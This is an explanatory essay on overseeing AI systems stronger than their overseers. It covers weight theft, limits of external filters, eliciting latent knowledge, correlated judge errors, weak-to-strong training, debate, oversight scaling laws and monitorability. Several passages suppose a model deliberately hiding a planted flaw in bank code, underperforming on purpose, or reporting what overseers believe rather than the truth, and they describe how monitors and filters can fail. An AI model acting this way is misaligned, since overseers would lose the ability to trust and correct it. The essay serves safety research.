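The main argument against keeping a dangerous capability is that someone might steal it or an insider might misuse it. Bowen and colleagues warn that the risk is especially serious for organisations that keep unprotected weights for research. A thief who took Fable's weights would not get its external classifiers, and fine-tuning can undo the model's own training to refuse. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that stripping safeguards from open models tends to increase dangerous capability more in larger models.

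Concentrating the capability also concentrates decisions about its use. Anthropic, in consultation with the US government, chooses who gets Mythos, and in June it cut off users everywhere because of a single order. To detect attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic now keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including that of business customers. It restricts access to the data and doesn't train on it, but customers still lose some privacy, partly because the model can do dangerous things.

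The case for keeping the capability is strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders must find flaws before they can fix them. If a company removed the ability to find flaws from its own model, defenders would lose a tool, while attackers could still use other models. Vetted access lets defenders use the model without receiving its weights, so each new partner doesn't create another copy to steal, although it does create another account that could be compromised.

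Anthropic's protein designers estimate that Mythos 5 sped up parts of their work about tenfold, and 9 of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates. Anthropic's models also outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, though Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them to do this. The skill is useful in gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers in this area. Since the skill seems to come from general biological reasoning, removing it might also remove much of what makes the model useful to biologists.

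How much safety a developer gains by deleting other copies depends on whether the treated model has lost the capability. If the treatment only suppressed it, a thief could take the public model's weights and recover it, so deleting the helpful-only version would help little. If the treatment removed it, the helpful-only version and the original weights may be the only places left to steal it from. Deleting them would then do the most good, but nobody could repeat the comparison that showed the removal had worked.

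## Overseeing systems stronger than the overseer

If a developer's newest model is the most capable one anywhere, no stronger model can check it. An overseer that lacks one of the model's capabilities may not recognise dangerous uses of that capability. The overseer can get the missing knowledge from the model itself or from an equally capable one, but then the oversight depends on the honesty of whichever model supplied it.

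Suppose the model writes a million lines of code for a bank, and one line lets an outsider move money. A weaker overseer may read that line without noticing the flaw. The developer could ask the model whether the code is safe, but the model may hide a flaw it added on purpose or miss one it added by accident.

### Why a weaker overseer may miss the danger

The worry about weak overseers assumes that separating dangerous work from harmless work takes information, as it does for any selective method, and that an overseer can't have this information without the capability it oversees. The second assumption is often false. Perez and colleagues' classifier recognised offensive replies from a model 200 times its size, and Lean can check proofs it could never find.

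An overseer may also have advantages that don't depend on skill. It can spend longer on a decision than the model did, run the model's code on an isolated computer, or consult records that the model can't see. A tax inspector doesn't need to be better at accounting than a firm's accountant if the firm has to produce its receipts.

The second premise is most plausible when the work itself doesn't show the harm. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. Every step may look sensible, and an overseer would have to work out the plan's consequences to see the problem. Testing raises the same difficulty. Studies have generally found that test writers weaker than the models they test still expose some failures,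 but fewer as the gap in capability widens.

### What an external filter can't guarantee

Ball and colleagues also proved that no efficient filter can make certain models safe. Their main theorem concerns a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the model. The filter must reject prompts that lead to harmful answers and let nearly all innocent ones through. While building it, the developer can ask the model as many questions as they like but can't look inside the model.

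The theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and that innocent prompts are varied. It also assumes that some cryptographic puzzles are quick to create but take a minimum amount of computing time to solve. Under these assumptions, for any source of varied innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter can't distinguish from the innocent ones.

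The assumption about speed reflects the overseer's dilemma. Ball and colleagues argue that if the filter were as powerful as the model, the developer could use the filter instead of the untrusted model, and would have to find a way to align the filter.

A second theorem concerns filters applied to the model's answers. For every model, there is another with a similar running time whose answers are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

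Neither theorem shows that a filter must fail on ordinary models. The first establishes only that *some* model defeats the filter, and Ball and colleagues accept that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways. In the second, they also choose the standard of harm to suit the proof. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have repeatedly turned into real attacks. In 2016, for example, a thief used a seemingly artificial flaw in programs on the Ethereum network to steal more than $60 million. This history is a good reason not to promise that a filter will always work, but it doesn't show how well any particular filter works.

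The theorems also assume a limit on the filter's computing time, not on the information it contains, so they would still apply to a filter that contained all of chemistry. They apply only to filters outside the model. A probe can use the results of the model's own computation, which an external filter doesn't have time to repeat, so the theorem about prompts doesn't rule out probes.

Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. They apply this to a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could act as a guardrail for other systems. Its proponents acknowledge that the guardrail would have to be as intelligent as the system it guards. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system. One possible reason is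 that a system able to judge a plan might lack the skills, tools or training to carry it out, and their theorems don't rule this out.

### Asking the model what it knows

An overseer who can't judge a model's work might ask the model about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why the answers may be unreliable even if nobody trained the model to deceive.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that runs the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted picture looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict the false picture accurately, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering.

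The developer adds a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal. People can't answer these questions reliably in complicated cases, so the developer trains the reporter on simple ones and hopes it will answer honestly in the complicated ones too.

Two different reporters could do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the AI has represented into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when a person would be wrong, so a simulator would report that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering would fool a person.

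Human mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If people answer 2 per cent of the training questions wrongly, a perfect direct translator matches 98 per cent of their answers and a perfect simulator matches all of them, so training rewards the simulator for repeating human errors.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into a theorem. They distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which report what the system believes. If the system observes *o*, its answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest when

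Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every other answer *y*′,

where the probabilities come from the system's own model of the world. A weather system that wrongly believes the sun is shining gives an honest but untruthful answer if it reports sunshine.

"Latent" here means hidden from the person asking. The system may have observed something that the person hasn't, or may understand the same data better. In one example, a drone and its operator both receive readings from a laser scanner, but only the drone can use them to identify nearby objects.

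Friedl and colleagues show that a sufficiently capable system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding correct answers can reward honesty. This is difficult when the evaluator can't judge the answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every optimal system will simulate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the result may still be a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere. For example, an engineer might label every program in the training data correctly, and the system could still learn to predict the engineer's verdict rather than whether the code works.

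The second result shows what may happen but doesn't estimate how often. It applies to training that doesn't favour one system over another when both perform equally well, whereas real training methods tend to favour some solutions. If a direct translator is simpler to learn than a simulator of human beliefs, training might usually produce the translator. The result also covers only feedback on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine activations. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

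*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that current models' reports are informative. It inferred a model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then asked the model a single question about the event's probability and measured how much of the belief's predictive power the answer captured. For the best models, the answer captured over 90 per cent. Weaker models' answers summarised their beliefs much less accurately.

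This suggests that capable models usually give consistent answers, which an overseer needs. But the study inferred the models' beliefs from their outputs, so a model that gave consistently misleading answers could also do well. The same limitation applies to models that deliberately underperform.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to use a model's knowledge of its evaluators. Developers would train the model under oversight of varying quality, tell it each time how good the oversight was, and then ask it to behave as if the oversight were ideal. This would work only if the model extrapolated correctly from the oversight used in training to better oversight that training never included.

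### When the overseer is an equal

A developer could instead consult a model from another company. Even if that model is perfectly honest, it helps only if it notices the first model's mistakes, and the two may make the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. They agreed about 60 per cent of the time. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

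Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because exam writers often include a wrong answer that looks right to anyone who half understands the subject. Shared mistakes are a problem for oversight whatever their cause. Suppose two models each get 10 per cent of the questions wrong. If their errors were independent and random, they would share a mistake on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.3 per cent of the questions. If they always failed on the same questions and gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, they would share a mistake on 6 per cent. A second model checking the first would then miss about twenty times as many errors.

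Kim and colleagues also tested individual models as judges, using each judge's own answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. A weak overseer may therefore reject a stronger system's good work as well as accept its bad work.

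Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They measured similarity by

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A score of 0 means that the models are no more alike than independent ones, and a score of 1 means complete agreement.

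In one study, nine models judged 39 others' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen2.5 model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 41 per cent. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, the models best able to understand a leading system's work may also be the most likely to share its blind spots.

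More recent evidence supports this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. Their errors were correlated, and remained so when the researchers used each company's higher-tier models. Shared training could explain this, but so could disagreement among the human raters whose labels defined the errors.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

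The most direct reply to the dilemma is that a strong model may need only a rough indication of what its overseers want. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with small models in place of human overseers:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those labels.
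3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to estimate the best it could do.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct answers − small model).

If a small model scores 60 per cent, and a large model scores 70 per cent when trained on the small model's labels and 80 per cent when trained on correct ones, then training on the small model's labels has recovered half of the 20-point gap. A large model that only imitated the small one would recover none of it.

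The large models consistently did better than their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, training recovered about 25 per cent of the gap. This rose to nearly 80 per cent when Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the teacher's labels.

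The results were less encouraging on other tasks. In chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap, though students only slightly stronger than their teachers could recover more than 40 per cent. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10 per cent and hardly ever more than 20. This poor result matters most because the task is the closest to current alignment training.

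Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already represents many relevant tasks, and that the weak labels only bring out this knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this claim for simplified networks. Under its assumptions, weak labels bring out features that the strong model learned in pretraining, without erasing its knowledge of other tasks. The weak overseer therefore doesn't need the capability itself, but only because it relies on the strong model's knowledge.

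Goel and colleagues found that the teacher can also contribute knowledge of its own. They repeated the procedure with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks:

| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Large model before training | 75.1 |
| Small teacher | 79.2 |
| Large model trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5 |
| Large model trained on correct answers | 86.3 |
| Estimated limit if the student also learned all that the teacher knew | 89.2 |

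On these averages, the students recovered about 46 per cent of the gap. They gained more when they differed more from their teachers. Students were right 42 per cent of the time in cases where the teacher was right and the large model trained on correct answers was wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from the teacher. However, these tasks have few possible answers, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of it.

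Labels from a weak model can sometimes be as useful as human ones. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), researchers trained a model with half a billion weights on 30 per cent of a collection of human preferences, had it label the rest, and used those labels to train models with 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models' average win rate against models without this training, as judged by an automatic rater, was 56.6 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent for models trained on human labels. The improvements are small, and the questions covered subjects such as baking and engineering, where a small model may predict people's preferences quite well.

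Larger gaps between teacher and student seem harder to close. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of the gap recovered in an image-recognition test fell steadily as the teacher became weaker. In the theoretical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the teacher must perform well on new examples, and the student must not train for too long on the teacher's labels.

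Burns and colleagues found that when a student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to copy the teacher's errors. They could find the best point to stop training by checking the student against correct answers, but people overseeing a superhuman model wouldn't have those answers.

They also point out two ways in which their experiments may be too easy. The large models had probably already seen these tasks done well in human-written text, whereas the training data may contain no examples of superhuman performance. Future models will also probably understand human behaviour in detail, which would make it easier for them to imitate their overseers' mistakes. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of the errors made by their small-model teachers than smaller students did, but human errors might be much easier to learn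 for a student that had read billions of pages by and about people.

### Debate and critique

Developers can try to improve weak judgements instead of training on them as they are. Critique is the simplest method. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, a model's criticism helped reviewers find more of the planted flaws. The overseer doesn't have to search a million lines of code for a flaw if a critic can point to the line and explain what is wrong with it.

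Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a more ambitious method in *AI safety via debate*. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides which argued better. The researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

Debate could help a great deal because the judge needs to examine only the points in dispute. If an argument rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, the lowest level contains a million claims, too many for a judge to check. In a debate, one model challenges one claim as false, then the weakest support for that claim, and after six choices reaches a single statement the judge can assess. Irving and colleagues use an analogy with complexity theory to show that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle a much larger class of questions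 through debate than by checking one model's evidence.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate using questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Without help, language-model judges answered 48 per cent of the questions correctly and human judges 60 per cent. After a debate, these figures rose to 76 and 88 per cent.

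These judges lacked information rather than skill, and could understand a relevant passage once a debater quoted it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Weak judges did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see, but debate did not consistently help on other tasks.

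An overseer can use debate without trusting either model, as long as one of them exposes the other's errors. This fails if both overlook a flaw because they learned from similar data. The judge may also be unable to follow the decisive step, for example if it depends on mathematics that has no simpler explanation. Debate is therefore most promising when the flaw is hard to find but easy to understand once pointed out.

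### How oversight changes with the gap in capability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system pulls ahead. They treat oversight as a game and give both players Elo ratings, the system that chess organisations use. If the overseen system's rating in the game is *g* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

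1 / (1 + 10^(*g*/400)).

At equal ratings this is 50 per cent, and at a gap of 400 points it is about 9 per cent. A model's rating in a particular game may not rise in step with its general capability. In their framework, the rating stays flat while the model is too weak to play properly, then rises, then levels off once further ability no longer helps.

The researchers tested oversight in four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They also studied *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. When the strongest model was 400 points above the first overseer in general capability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent for hidden flaws in code and 9.4 per cent in the war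 game. The estimates were lower for larger gaps.

Whether several small steps work better than one large one depends on how reliable each step is. Suppose, as a simplification, that game ratings rise at the same rate as general ones, and that an overseer succeeds 95 per cent of the time against a system 100 points ahead. By the formula, it would succeed 77 per cent of the time against a system 400 points ahead, while four steps of 100 points would all succeed 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). If each step succeeded only 60 per cent of the time, direct oversight across 400 points would succeed 21 per cent of the time and four steps only 13 per cent. Burns and colleagues found a similar contrast in training. Using intermediate models as teachers helped in chess, where small steps worked well, but not in predicting people's preferences.

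The estimates depend on how well such games represent real oversight. A player in Mafia must find a liar within a few rounds, while a company can delay a release for months. But the differences between the games are informative, since the same gap in general capability did much less damage in debate than in the search for hidden flaws.

### Asking for work that proves itself

Some tasks seem to escape the dilemma. When the work comes with a certificate, as a proof in Lean does, the checker doesn't have to match the system's skill or rely on its honesty. An overseer could therefore accept only work that a simple program can check. The bank could require a formal proof that no transfer ever happens without the account holder's approval, and leave the stronger system to find the proof. As systems get better at proving things, they could supply certificates for more of their work, which would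 make this kind of oversight easier.

People would still have to write the requirement, and a stronger system might satisfy it in a harmful way they had not foreseen. Many decisions, such as whether a business plan treats clients fairly, also lack a precise requirement to prove. Goel and colleagues add that even when work is easier to check than to produce, model judges may favour the style of systems like themselves. This bias affects judges that rely on impressions, but not a program like Lean.

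### Monitoring in practice

In everyday use, companies commonly have one leading AI system monitor another. The monitor reads the other system's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well monitors can catch a particular system. Reasoning text can reveal the purpose of an action the monitor would otherwise not understand, but only if the system writes down the reasons that matter.

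AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which draws on 25 expert interviews, warned that advances in AI could weaken oversight. AISI has since tracked the properties that make monitoring possible when it tests new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected. If reasoning text becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on a system's actions, which are hardest to judge when the system is more capable than its monitor.
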